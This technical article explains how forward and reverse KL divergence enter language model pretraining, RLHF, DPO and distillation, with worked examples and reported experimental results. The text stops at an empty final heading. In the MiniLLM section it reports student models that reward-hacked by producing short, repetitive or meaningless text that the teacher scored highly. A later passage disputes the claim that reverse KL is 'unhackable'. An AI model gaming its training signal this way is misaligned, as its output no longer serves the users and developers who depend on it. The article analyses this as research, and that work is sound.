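# Forward and reverse KL divergence in language model alignment, and how the choice changes behavior

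## The two directions of KL divergence and where each enters training

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951, and it is now used in nearly every stage of training a language model. Developers minimize it when a model learns to predict text from the internet, and again when a small model learns to copy a larger one. When a model learns from ratings of its answers, they also use it to keep the model from drifting too far from where it started.

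KL divergence is not symmetric, so the divergence from p to q generally differs from the divergence from q to p. A model that makes one small can behave quite differently from a model that makes the other small. Researchers disagree about how much this explains in real systems, for instance when a model's answers lose variety or when it forgets earlier skills. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because two people who both speak of "reverse KL" may be comparing different pairs of distributions.

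### One ratio, two averages

A language model reads a prompt and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model amounts to a distribution over all the responses it could give. Call that distribution q. Training compares q with a target distribution p, which might be the text that people write or the answers of a stronger model. For any single response y, the ratio of p(y) to q(y) shows how much the two disagree about it. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, and the direction depends on which distribution supplies the average:

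Forward KL: KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Reverse KL: KL(q || p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

The sums run over all responses, and the unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Both divergences are nonnegative and equal zero only when the two distributions are identical. Forward KL averages over samples from the target, while reverse KL averages over samples from the model.

The weight in front of each logarithm explains most of the difference. Suppose the target often produces a response that the model almost never gives. Forward KL gives that response the large weight p(y), and its logarithm grows without limit as q(y) shrinks. Reverse KL gives it the weight q(y), which is nearly zero, so the term nearly vanishes. Now suppose the model often gives a response that the target almost never produces. Reverse KL weights this response heavily, and the penalty can be arbitrarily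 large, while forward KL gives it the tiny weight p(y). Forward KL still penalizes this mistake indirectly, because probabilities sum to one and any probability the model puts on such responses leaves less for the target's common ones.

Forward KL is often called mass-covering because a model trained to minimize it tends to put some probability wherever the target has any. Reverse KL is often called mode-seeking because the model tends to concentrate on some of the target's peaks, or modes, and leave out others. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) illustrates both with a learner that watches an expert steer around a tree. The expert goes left half the time and right half the time, but the learner can only represent a single bell curve of fixed width over steering directions. Under forward KL, the best such curve covers left, right and everything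 between, so the learner frequently hits the tree. Under reverse KL, the learner settles on one side and always goes that way.

### A worked example

We can compute a version with three outcomes by hand. Let the target over (left, middle, right) be (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), and suppose the model has only two settings. Setting A is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), which puts most of the probability on left. Setting B is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is uniform. The table gives each outcome's contribution to the KL divergence in nats.

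| Divergence | Setting | Left | Middle | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | A | −0.298 | −0.018 | 1.118 | 0.80 |
| Forward KL | B | 0.189 | −0.056 | 0.189 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL | A | 0.547 | 0.046 | −0.114 | 0.48 |
| Reverse KL | B | −0.128 | 0.938 | −0.128 | 0.68 |

Setting B has the lower forward KL, and setting A has the lower reverse KL. A single term decides each comparison. Setting A gives "right" a probability of 0.05 where the target gives 0.49, which adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.05), or 1.118 nats, to its forward KL. Setting B gives "middle" a probability of 1/3 where the target gives 0.02, which adds (1/3) × ln(0.333/0.02), or 0.938 nats, to its reverse KL. Individual terms can be negative, but the totals cannot.

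The two directions conflict here only because neither setting can match the target. If the model had a third setting equal to the target, (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), that setting would minimize both divergences, bringing them to zero. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) state that every divergence has the same minimum when the family of available models includes the target, but that otherwise the best model can depend strongly on the divergence.

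In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fitted two kinds of distribution to a target with several peaks. A two-parameter bell curve gave the textbook results, settling on one peak under reverse KL and spreading widely under forward KL. A flexible distribution, which could set each outcome's probability separately, approximated the whole target well under both. A large language model is more like the flexible distribution than the bell curve, so judging by capacity alone, the usual labels "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL may mislead.

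Difficulty in optimization, like limited capacity, can also keep a model from its target. Go and colleagues note that different divergences give the optimizer different landscapes, some easier to descend than others. A blog post, *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025), reports anecdotally that some early pretraining experiments accidentally minimized reverse KL. The models rapidly collapsed toward similar-looking outputs, with lower reverse KL and higher forward KL than models trained the usual way. The post gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but it suggests that the two directions can conflict again when training stops short of the optimum.

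### The wider family of f-divergences

Both directions belong to a larger family. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the ratio of target to model, and average over the model:

D_f(p || q) = Σ q(y) f(p(y) / q(y))

Each choice of f gives one f-divergence. Go and colleagues add a term for responses to which the model gives exactly zero probability, where the ratio is undefined. The penalty for such a response depends on how fast f grows for large ratios. This limiting growth rate and the value of f at zero show which mismatches receive an infinite penalty under each divergence.

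| Divergence | f(t), with t = p/q | Missing part of the target entirely | Producing what the target never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | t log t | Infinite cost | Finite cost |
| Reverse KL | −log t | Finite cost | Infinite cost |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | Infinite cost | Finite cost |
| Total variation | ½ × the absolute value of t − 1 | Finite cost | Finite cost |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ [t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2)] | Finite cost | Finite cost |

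Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of two KL divergences, each comparing one of the distributions with their midpoint. Jensen–Shannon and total variation are symmetric, so they have no forward and reverse versions. In the worked example, they still rank B as closer to the target than A, as forward KL does. Jensen–Shannon is 0.14 nats for A and 0.10 for B, and total variation is 0.44 for A and 0.31 for B.

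Which KL direction a function f gives depends on the order of the arguments. Ke and colleagues put the expert first, as in the table, so t log t gives forward KL. Go and colleagues put the model first, which inverts the ratio, so −log t gives forward KL. Copying a formula from one paper into code based on the other will therefore reverse the intended direction of training.

### Forward KL in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

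Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same procedure to a smaller set of prompts with good responses. In both, the developer draws a text from the data and adjusts the model to make that text more probable. The quantity that falls during training is the cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y) over texts from the data. A one-line rearrangement connects it to forward KL:

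KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log q(y) = cross-entropy − H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the target, which measures how spread out the target is and does not depend on the model. Cross-entropy and forward KL therefore differ by a constant, so minimizing one minimizes the other. In the three-outcome example, H(p) is 0.78 nats, so the cross-entropies of A and B are 1.58 and 1.10, and the gap between them is the same 0.48 nats as before. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives the loss for supervised fine-tuning this way. Strictly, the target is the distribution of the training set, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes it, and this distribution is only a proxy for how the people who produced the text write.

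Developers use forward KL here more out of necessity than because they prefer covering mass. A corpus provides samples from p but no way to calculate p(y), the probability that a human would have written a given text y. Reverse KL requires p(y) for text that the model generates. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* extends this argument to all f-divergences. If t = p(y)/q(y), the gradient of any f-divergence is the average, over samples from p, of the gradient of log q(y) weighted by f(t)/t − f′(t). Computing this without knowing p requires the weight to be the same for every t, which is true only when f(t) = t log t, apart from scaling and added terms that leave the gradient unchanged. Forward KL is therefore the only f-divergence that a developer can minimize by this kind of gradient descent from samples alone.

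### Reward with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward R(y), a score for any response y the model produces, rather than a collection of ideal responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. In mathematics or programming, it can come from an automatic check of the answer.

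Maximizing average reward on its own gives a degenerate result. If one response scores highest, the best possible policy (the field's word for the model, which it writes as π in place of q) gives that response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley stress that this would hold even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because plain reward maximization places no value on a spread of answers. The standard remedy keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref, and subtracts a charge for moving away from it:

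J(π) = average of R(y) under π − β KL(π || π_ref)

The number β sets the regularization strength, so the reward dominates when β is small. Lambert describes this kind of KL penalty as the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026.

A few lines of algebra give the optimum. Write the penalty out as an average over π:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [R(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)]

Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), everything fits under a single logarithm:

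J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The denominator is positive but does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), turns it into a proper distribution:

p(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this back leaves

J(π) = −β KL(π || p) + β log Z

Because Z does not depend on π, raising J is equivalent to lowering KL(π || p), the reverse KL from the trained model to p. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that p maximizes J among all distributions. They also proved that within a restricted family, such as the distributions that one neural network can represent, the maximizer is the member with the smallest reverse KL to p. GX-Chen and colleagues add that the gradients of J and the reverse KL are equal up to the factor −β, so the equivalence holds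 throughout exact gradient training as well as at the optimum. The same derivation applies to each prompt separately, and each prompt has its own Z.

The target p is the reference model reweighted, or tilted, by the exponential of the reward divided by β. Suppose the reference probabilities for (left, middle, right) are (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) and only "left" earns a reward, which is 1. With β = 1, the weight on "left" grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, and the target becomes roughly (0.72, 0.01, 0.27). With β = 0.25, the factor is e⁴, about 55, and the target is about (0.98, 0.001, 0.02). In the second case, a model that almost always goes left matches its target closely, so its lack of variety comes from the objective.

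Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the exponential form through control theory in the 2000s and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning around 2010, and notes that work on language models largely rediscovered it. Dymetman's proof needs only the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero exactly when its two arguments are equal, so it uses no calculus.

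### From whole responses to single tokens

The divergences so far compare distributions over entire responses, but training code mostly works token by token. Moving from one level to the other has an easily missed consequence that matters most in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher model whose token probabilities are available at every position.

A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between teacher and student is a sum over positions. To average that sum, one has to say who wrote the response. Forward KL averages over teacher responses. At each position the prefix, meaning the prompt plus all the tokens so far, comes from the teacher, and so does the next token over which the average runs. Reverse KL averages over student responses, and both come from the student. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL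 and Trajectories*, write out the two decompositions:

KL(teacher || student) = the sum over positions of token-level forward KL, averaged over teacher-written prefixes

KL(student || teacher) = the sum over positions of token-level reverse KL, averaged over student-written prefixes

Changing the direction of the KL divergence over whole responses changes both how the student and teacher are compared at each position and which positions they are compared at. The choice of positions can matter as much as the comparison itself. For example, a student might tend to drop a minus sign halfway through a calculation, which the teacher never does. The forward objective uses only teacher-written prefixes, so it has no term for what the student should do after making the error. Student-written prefixes regularly contain the error, so the reverse objective includes the teacher's probabilities for how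 to continue from there.

Developers usually pair forward KL with off-policy distillation, which trains on text from a source other than the student, and reverse KL with on-policy distillation, which trains on the student's own text. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the responses and the student trains on them with cross-entropy. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and each token's score is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Zhao and colleagues show that, with the prefix held fixed, training with this score as the reward is equivalent to gradient descent on the token-level reverse KL. At the token level, though, a developer can apply either direction to either kind of prefix, which gives four objectives. Experiments that vary the two choices separately can test which one causes an observed effect.

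### Fitting a target and staying near a reference

The training methods above use KL divergence in two ways. In pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and distillation, it is a fitting divergence, which the developer minimizes to make the model match a target. It would reach zero if the match were exact. In the reinforcement learning objective, KL(π || π_ref) is a penalty divergence. It starts at zero because training begins from the reference model, and if it stayed there, the model would have learned nothing from the run.

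The penalty term and the divergence to the tilted target are easy to confuse because both are reverse KL and both appear in the identity for J. Korbak, Perez and Buckley say that they are different. In the numerical example with β = 1, the penalty rises from 0 to 0.11 nats as the model moves from the reference to its optimum, while the divergence to the tilted target falls from 0.12 nats to 0.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that maximizing reward minus a forward-KL penalty is not in general equivalent to minimizing forward KL to any fixed target. The optimum also has a different form from the one under a reverse-KL penalty. The argument that forward KL covers mass when fitting a model to data therefore cannot simply be applied to forward KL as a penalty. The bell-curve explanation of reverse KL does not apply to a reverse penalty by itself either, because it assumes a target the model cannot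 match. The trained model can match the reference model, since it starts as a copy of it. Any narrowing must come from the reward, from the way reward and penalty combine, or from imperfect optimization.

Training can also fit the reward-based target in the forward direction. The simplest recipe is to sample many answers, discard the wrong ones and fine-tune on the rest with cross-entropy. If the reference model writes the answers, the remaining ones follow its distribution restricted to correct answers, which is the tilted target for a right-or-wrong reward as β approaches zero. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* interprets this procedure as minimizing forward KL to the same kind of target for which reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL. Generative Distributional Control (GDC) is a more general method of this type. Its users specify a target explicitly, such as the original model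 with all curse words excluded, and then minimize forward KL to it.

GDC cannot draw samples from its target directly, but it can calculate the target probability of any given text, up to a constant. Go and colleagues use this to derive a gradient for every f-divergence that needs only the model's own samples. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, each sampled response gets a score, and training adjusts the response's probability accordingly. For forward KL the score is p(y)/q(y), the response's probability under the target divided by its probability under the model. For reverse KL it is log [p(y)/q(y)], apart from a constant that cancels on average. A response that is a hundred times more probable under the target than under the model scores 100 under forward KL and 4.6 under reverse KL. One that is a hundred times less probable scores 0.01 and −4.6. Forward KL therefore strongly promotes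 the rare sample that the model has been neglecting, and reduces bad responses mainly by promoting others in their place, while reverse KL reduces them directly. Large, rare scores also make gradients noisy. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues found that GDC's training algorithm has this problem much as standard reinforcement learning does, and they borrowed a noise-reduction technique from the latter.

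Imitation learning is a branch of robotics and control in which a learner copies an expert's actions. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) describes its main algorithms in terms of the divergences they minimize. Behavior cloning, the counterpart of supervised fine-tuning, minimizes forward KL between the expert's and the learner's actions in situations the expert encountered. DAgger compares actions in the same way, but it collects situations from the learner's own attempts and asks the expert what to do in them, much like forward KL on student-written prefixes. Two adversarial methods, AIRL and GAIL, train a classifier to tell expert behavior from the learner's, and they match the distribution of situations as well as actions. AIRL minimizes reverse KL, and GAIL minimizes Jensen–Shannon divergence with a bonus for entropy.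 These labels depend somewhat on the analysis. Ke and colleagues classify DAgger under total variation, because its training loss gives an upper bound on the total variation between whole trajectories.

Preference optimization learns directly from pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses reverse KL as a penalty, though no KL term appears in the loss. DPO solves the tilted optimum for the reward, which gives R(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. The Z term cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO then trains the model so that these implied reward differences predict people's choices. The loss is itself a cross-entropy, but over which of two responses someone preferred, and the reverse-KL penalty enters only through the form of the implied reward and through β.

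| Method | Fitting divergence | Penalty divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, behavior cloning | Forward KL to the data or the expert | None |
| AIRL | Reverse KL to the expert | None |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon to the expert | None (entropy bonus) |
| Off-policy distillation | Forward KL to the teacher | None |
| On-policy distillation | Reverse KL to the teacher | None |
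| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Reverse KL to the tilted target, by implication | Reverse KL to the reference model |
| GDC | Forward KL to an explicit target | None (the target is built to stay near the original model) |
| DPO | Cross-entropy on preference labels | Reverse KL to the reference model, by implication |

The table shows standard forms, but developers often combine them, for example by adding a penalty to a distillation loss. Later versions of DPO replace the implied reverse KL with other f-divergences. The main reason given is that reverse KL is mode-seeking and so reduces diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that reasoning and argue that the tilted target is the more likely cause.

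## The case for mode-seeking objectives in imitation and distillation

The best argument for reverse KL as a fitting divergence applies when a learner cannot copy everything its teacher does. A mode-seeking objective leads such a learner to drop some behaviors and do the others well. When two behaviors are incompatible, such as passing a tree on the left and passing it on the right, dropping one is plainly better than averaging them. Robotics researchers made this argument in 2019, and from 2023 others applied it to small language models that learn from larger ones.

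### Going around an obstacle

Many tasks have several good solutions, and an expert with no preference among them will demonstrate a mixture. Ke and colleagues argue that the learner often needs only one. An earlier method, InfoGAIL, tries to find every solution and learn a separate policy for each, but they expect this to become prohibitively slow as the number of solutions grows. They also favor reverse KL partly for safety, arguing that if no available policy matches the expert, the developer should choose an objective that makes the learner fail predictably. If the expert sometimes turns left and sometimes right, a learner that always turns left does something the expert has shown to work, whereas one that averages the two may do something nobody has demonstrated.

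The first tests used problems small enough to check every policy. In one, the expert picks action a or action b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner has three policies. A always picks a, B always picks b, and M picks a and b with a small probability ε each and otherwise picks c. Suppose ε is 0.05, so M takes the wrong action 90% of the time. The forward KL is ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.3 nats, for M and infinite for A, because A never picks b. The reverse KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for A and infinite for M, because M picks c. Minimizing forward KL therefore selects M, even though A and B never take a wrong action.

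When Ke and colleagues enumerated the policies, A had the lowest reverse KL, and M had the lowest forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence. They found the same pattern on a three-by-three grid where the expert walks around an undesirable central square on either side. The policy with the lowest reverse KL took one of the two routes, while the policy with the lowest forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence headed between them.

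The evidence from harder tasks is weaker. Ke and colleagues compared reverse KL with GAIL on six simulated robots. Both methods got stuck so often that the researchers mixed the true reward into the training signal with a weight of 20%. Reverse KL then reached higher scores on three robots and similar scores on the other three. But the demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning policy with a single way of moving. The learner had no incompatible behaviors to average, so the obstacle argument cannot explain the higher scores.

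### Direction or visited states

By 2019, GAIL and AIRL were outperforming behavior cloning by a wide margin when demonstrations were scarce. Both are inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer what the expert is trying to achieve and train the learner to achieve it. Both use divergences that are more mode-seeking than behavior cloning's, which could explain their advantage. Another possible explanation is that they also match the situations, or states, that the expert reaches, which behavior cloning does not do.

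Ghasemipour and colleagues separated the two explanations by building a method called FAIRL, which works like AIRL but minimizes forward KL.

| Method | Divergence | What it compares | States used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Forward KL | Actions | The expert's |
| DAgger | Forward KL | Actions | Increasingly the learner's |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon | States and actions | Both |
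| AIRL | Reverse KL | States and actions | Both |
| FAIRL | Forward KL | States and actions | Both |

FAIRL differs from AIRL only in its reward. Both use a classifier to estimate ℓ, the logarithm of the ratio between how often the expert visits a given state and takes a given action and how often the learner does. AIRL uses ℓ as the reward, so the average reward over the learner's behavior is minus the reverse KL. FAIRL uses −ℓ exp(ℓ). The factor exp(ℓ) turns the average over the learner's behavior into an average over the expert's, so the mean reward becomes minus the forward KL.

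With only four demonstrations, the learners earned these average rewards on four simulated robots:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

Matching states as well as actions raised the scores by thousands of points. Switching the direction of the KL divergence raised or lowered them by less than 600, and Ghasemipour and colleagues say that further tuning could put either method ahead. DAgger, which uses forward KL on states that the learner reaches, scored close to both methods when all three had 32 demonstrations. The researchers concluded that direction was not the main reason for the gains.

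A theorem from Ke and colleagues helps explain why two forward-KL methods, behavior cloning and FAIRL, can differ so much. The divergence between two trajectory distributions is never smaller than the divergence between their average state-action distributions. Behavior cloning minimizes the trajectory divergence and FAIRL minimizes the state-action divergence, so behavior cloning minimizes an upper bound on FAIRL's objective. That bound can be very loose. An error of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over a thousand steps, and a bound of 10 nats guarantees almost nothing about which states the learner visits.

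However, the experiment does not settle the obstacle argument. Ghasemipour and colleagues also took their demonstrations from trained policies, and they say that testing the value of mode-seeking would require experts with several distinct behaviors.

In robotics, reverse KL can be hard to estimate when the expert supplies only examples. The learner must estimate the ratio between two unknown distributions, and Ke and colleagues warn that doing this accurately for reverse KL may take exponentially many samples. The difficulty shrinks if the learner can ask for the expert's probabilities in any state, which a teacher language model can supply but a human driver cannot readily provide. The reverse KL between trajectories then splits into one term per step, or one per token for a language model.

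### MiniLLM

In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) also apply the argument about limited capacity to language models. A model that sorts text into a few categories can cover every category to which its teacher assigns substantial probability, but open-ended questions have far more plausible answers than a small model can represent. A student trained to cover them all will sometimes give answers that the teacher almost never would, so Gu and colleagues prefer a student that skips the rare variants and gets the common answers right.

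The standard methods at the time used forward KL in two ways. In word-level distillation, the student matches the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position of a fixed set of texts. In sequence-level distillation, it trains on responses that the teacher has written. MiniLLM instead minimizes the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole responses. The student writes a response, and the token at position t gets the usual on-policy score r_t, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. MiniLLM trains on a sum of these scores:

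R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

Here T is the length of the response. Gradient descent raises the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to R_t, apart from a constant that averages out. Each token is therefore credited with its own score and the scores of all later tokens. This is policy-gradient reinforcement learning, with the teacher's log-probability as the reward and a bonus for tokens to which the student assigns low probability, which preserves some variety.

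When this gradient was used alone, its estimates were noisy and the student learned to write empty or repetitive text. To see why an empty response can score better, suppose the teacher leaves its answer empty 1% of the time. A student that always does so has a reverse KL of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A student that writes good 100-token answers but differs from the teacher by 0.1 nats per token has a reverse KL of 10 nats, so the objective favors the empty answer. Reverse KL encourages the student to concentrate on some of what the teacher does, but it does not guarantee that this will be the useful part.

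Gu and colleagues added three techniques. The first splits the gradient into a part for the token's own score and a part for later scores. They can calculate the first part exactly by summing over the vocabulary, which removes much of the noise. The second samples each token from a mixture that is 80% student and 20% teacher, which makes degenerate text less likely. Weights then correct for the teacher's share of the sampling. Exact weights would multiply together a ratio for every token so far and become very noisy, so Gu and colleagues kept only the current token's ratio and accepted some bias. The third divides the sum of later scores by the number of tokens left, which reduces the incentive to stop early.

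MiniLLM uses both forward and reverse KL. It fine-tunes the student on human-written responses before distilling with reverse KL, and during distillation it also trains the student on ordinary text with cross-entropy. Both the fine-tuning and the cross-entropy training minimize forward KL.

The experiments used about 12,500 instructions with human-written answers. The students had between 120 million and 7 billion parameters, and the teachers between 1.5 billion and 13 billion. GPT-4 rated the largest student's responses on three test sets, and the scores below are those ratings as a percentage of its ratings of reference answers.

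| Model and training | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 73.0 | 69.2 | 61.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, word-level distillation | 73.7 | 70.5 | 62.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, sequence-level distillation | 73.6 | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, MiniLLM | 76.4 | 73.1 | 64.1 |
| LLaMA-13B, the teacher | 79.0 | 75.5 | 65.1 |

On Dolly, MiniLLM closed 57% of the gap between the fine-tuned student and the teacher, while the better of the two distillation baselines closed 12%. MiniLLM also beat the baselines in almost every combination of model and test. Volunteers compared answers to 50 prompts, and they preferred MiniLLM's answers to the baselines' and rated them about as good as the teacher's.

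Much of this depends on the three devices in the training procedure. With a small GPT-2 student, the full method scored 24.6 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 23.3 for plain supervised fine-tuning. Its score fell to 23.7 without the split gradient, 20.4 without the teacher's share of the sampling and 14.7 without the length correction. The measured reverse KL still fell during these runs, so lowering it is evidently not enough to improve the text. Gu and colleagues found that the weaker students had learned short, repetitive or meaningless strings to which the teacher assigned high probability, which they called reward hacking.

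MiniLLM and the forward-KL methods performed about equally when the reference answer had five tokens or fewer, but MiniLLM did better on longer answers. Gu and colleagues explain that short answers offer few alternatives, so even a small student can cover them. The result could also reflect accumulated error, because longer answers give a student more chances to go wrong after its own earlier mistakes. When Gu and colleagues measured this error in a small GPT-2 model, it grew steadily under the baselines but stopped growing after about 150 tokens under MiniLLM. They credit the plateau to training on text the student samples itself.

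MiniLLM also tested for lost variety and found little. The share of distinct four-token sequences on Dolly was 99.0%, against 99.5% for supervised fine-tuning, and the loss on human-written answers rose slightly, from 3.89 to 3.95. The paper did not measure whether the student gives different answers to the same prompt, arguing that many applications need only one correct answer. Mode-seeking would likely reduce this kind of variety the most, so the results provide little evidence about diversity in creative or exploratory uses. The paper also reported better calibration than the standard methods.

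### Generalized knowledge distillation

MiniLLM changed the divergence and the training text together. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) separated the two choices. Its method, generalized knowledge distillation, lets the developer set the share of training text that the student writes and, separately, the divergence between the teacher's and student's next-token distributions. The method reduces to word-level distillation when it uses forward KL and no student text. If the student writes all the text, the developer can still choose forward KL, reverse KL or a Jensen–Shannon divergence weighted toward either.

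The method treats each student-written response as fixed text and compares the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities at every position. It does not adjust the student for how an early token affects the score of later ones. With reverse KL and only student-written text, its gradient is the first part of MiniLLM's split gradient, averaged over the length of the response. The student then has no incentive to end a response early to avoid later penalties. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this makes their method simpler and more stable than MiniLLM, which needs extra techniques to control noise, reward hacking and length.

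"On-Policy Distillation of Language Models" describes experiments that distilled a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 million to 800 million. Training on student-written text helped consistently. Averaged over student sizes, it improved students 2.1 times as much as standard distillation methods did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. These gains came without reverse KL, since the runs used forward KL for summarization and arithmetic, and for translation a Jensen–Shannon divergence weighted to behave much like forward KL.

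The best divergence varied by task. In translation, Jensen–Shannon divergences did better than either KL direction, though the gap narrowed with a larger student, as expected from the argument about capacity. In arithmetic, forward KL worked well on student-written solutions, and reverse KL also did well, especially when the training text was fixed. In summarization, divergences that were more mode-seeking gave better but less varied summaries when the student sampled at a temperature of 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. The divergence made little difference when the student always chose its most likely token.

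Lowering the sampling temperature after training is another way to avoid bad samples. A student trained with forward KL may put too much probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, but it will rarely produce them at a low temperature. Agarwal and colleagues found that as the temperature fell, students trained with different divergences became closer in output quality, and their outputs became less varied. Reverse KL has a clearer advantage when the student must be sampled at a temperature of 1, or when its probabilities matter directly.

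Their best result for reverse KL came from instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow many kinds of written request. They trained the student on data covering 62 tasks and tested it on two benchmark suites it had not trained on. Reverse KL on student-written text did much better than forward KL. They hypothesize that reverse KL helps the student focus on the main intent of an instruction instead of less relevant details. Because their framework can change the divergence without changing who writes the text, this result is more direct evidence that the direction of KL matters than MiniLLM's comparison with its baselines.

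Agarwal and colleagues also combined distillation with a reward for summaries that are consistent with the original article. The resulting objective resembles reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The distillation term serves as the penalty, but it ties the student to the teacher instead of a reference model, and the student starts some distance from the teacher. A small student's summaries improved, and it became more factually consistent than the teacher. The researchers recommend reverse KL, or a Jensen–Shannon divergence close to it, for developers who want to change an existing reinforcement learning setup as little as possible.

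### Scoring every token

The models in these experiments are small and dated, but the method spread to much larger ones. *On-Policy Distillation*, written in October 2025 by Kevin Lu and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, presents it as an alternative to reinforcement learning that takes less compute. In ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, a model may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Training on a teacher's solutions gives feedback on every token, but in situations the student may never reach. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token of the student's own attempts.

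The procedure uses the same token scores as MiniLLM. The teacher calculates them in one pass through each of the student's responses, without generating any text. A standard reinforcement learning update then treats each score as that token's reward. Thinking Machines Lab ignored each token's effect on later rewards, as generalized distillation does, after finding that including it did not help. Code that already has a KL penalty can be adapted by changing one line to replace the reference model with the teacher.

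The post illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the correct answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases and barely penalized the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the preceding text. A reward for the final answer alone would not have shown where the student went wrong.

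In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters reached 60% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, after training on 400,000 teacher-written solutions. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. Extrapolating from the earlier training, the company estimated that reaching 70% with more teacher-written text would take about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The post also reproduces results from the Qwen3 technical report, in which reinforcement learning raised a score of 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised the same starting score to 74.4% in 1,800.

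Thinking Machines Lab chose reverse KL because it fits naturally with reinforcement learning and leads the student to learn one specific behavior instead of spreading over several inferior ones. The lab also calls reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behavior. MiniLLM's empty and repetitive responses are a counterexample, since the teacher assigned them high probability too. Two differences that don't follow from the direction of the divergence may explain why Thinking Machines Lab had less trouble. Its reward for each token doesn't count later tokens, so stopping early brings no benefit, and its student had already trained on good solutions.

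The capacity argument also fits these experiments poorly. The company calculated compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher but used one with 8 billion, the same size as the student, because it performed slightly better. In another experiment, researchers trained a base model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original. The student matched its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning had taken, and the reverse KL fell almost to zero. The student could represent everything its teacher did, so limited capacity didn't force a choice between behaviors. The gain came from feedback on every token of the student's own text.

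The post also describes a limit of reverse KL on student-written text. If the student never produces a behavior, the teacher cannot score it, so training cannot easily introduce it. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses forward KL, can add the behavior first, and reverse KL can then refine it. Thinking Machines Lab did this with an assistant for its own staff. Training on a mixture of company documents and chat raised the model's score on internal questions from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the internal-question score to 41%.

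### Use in released models

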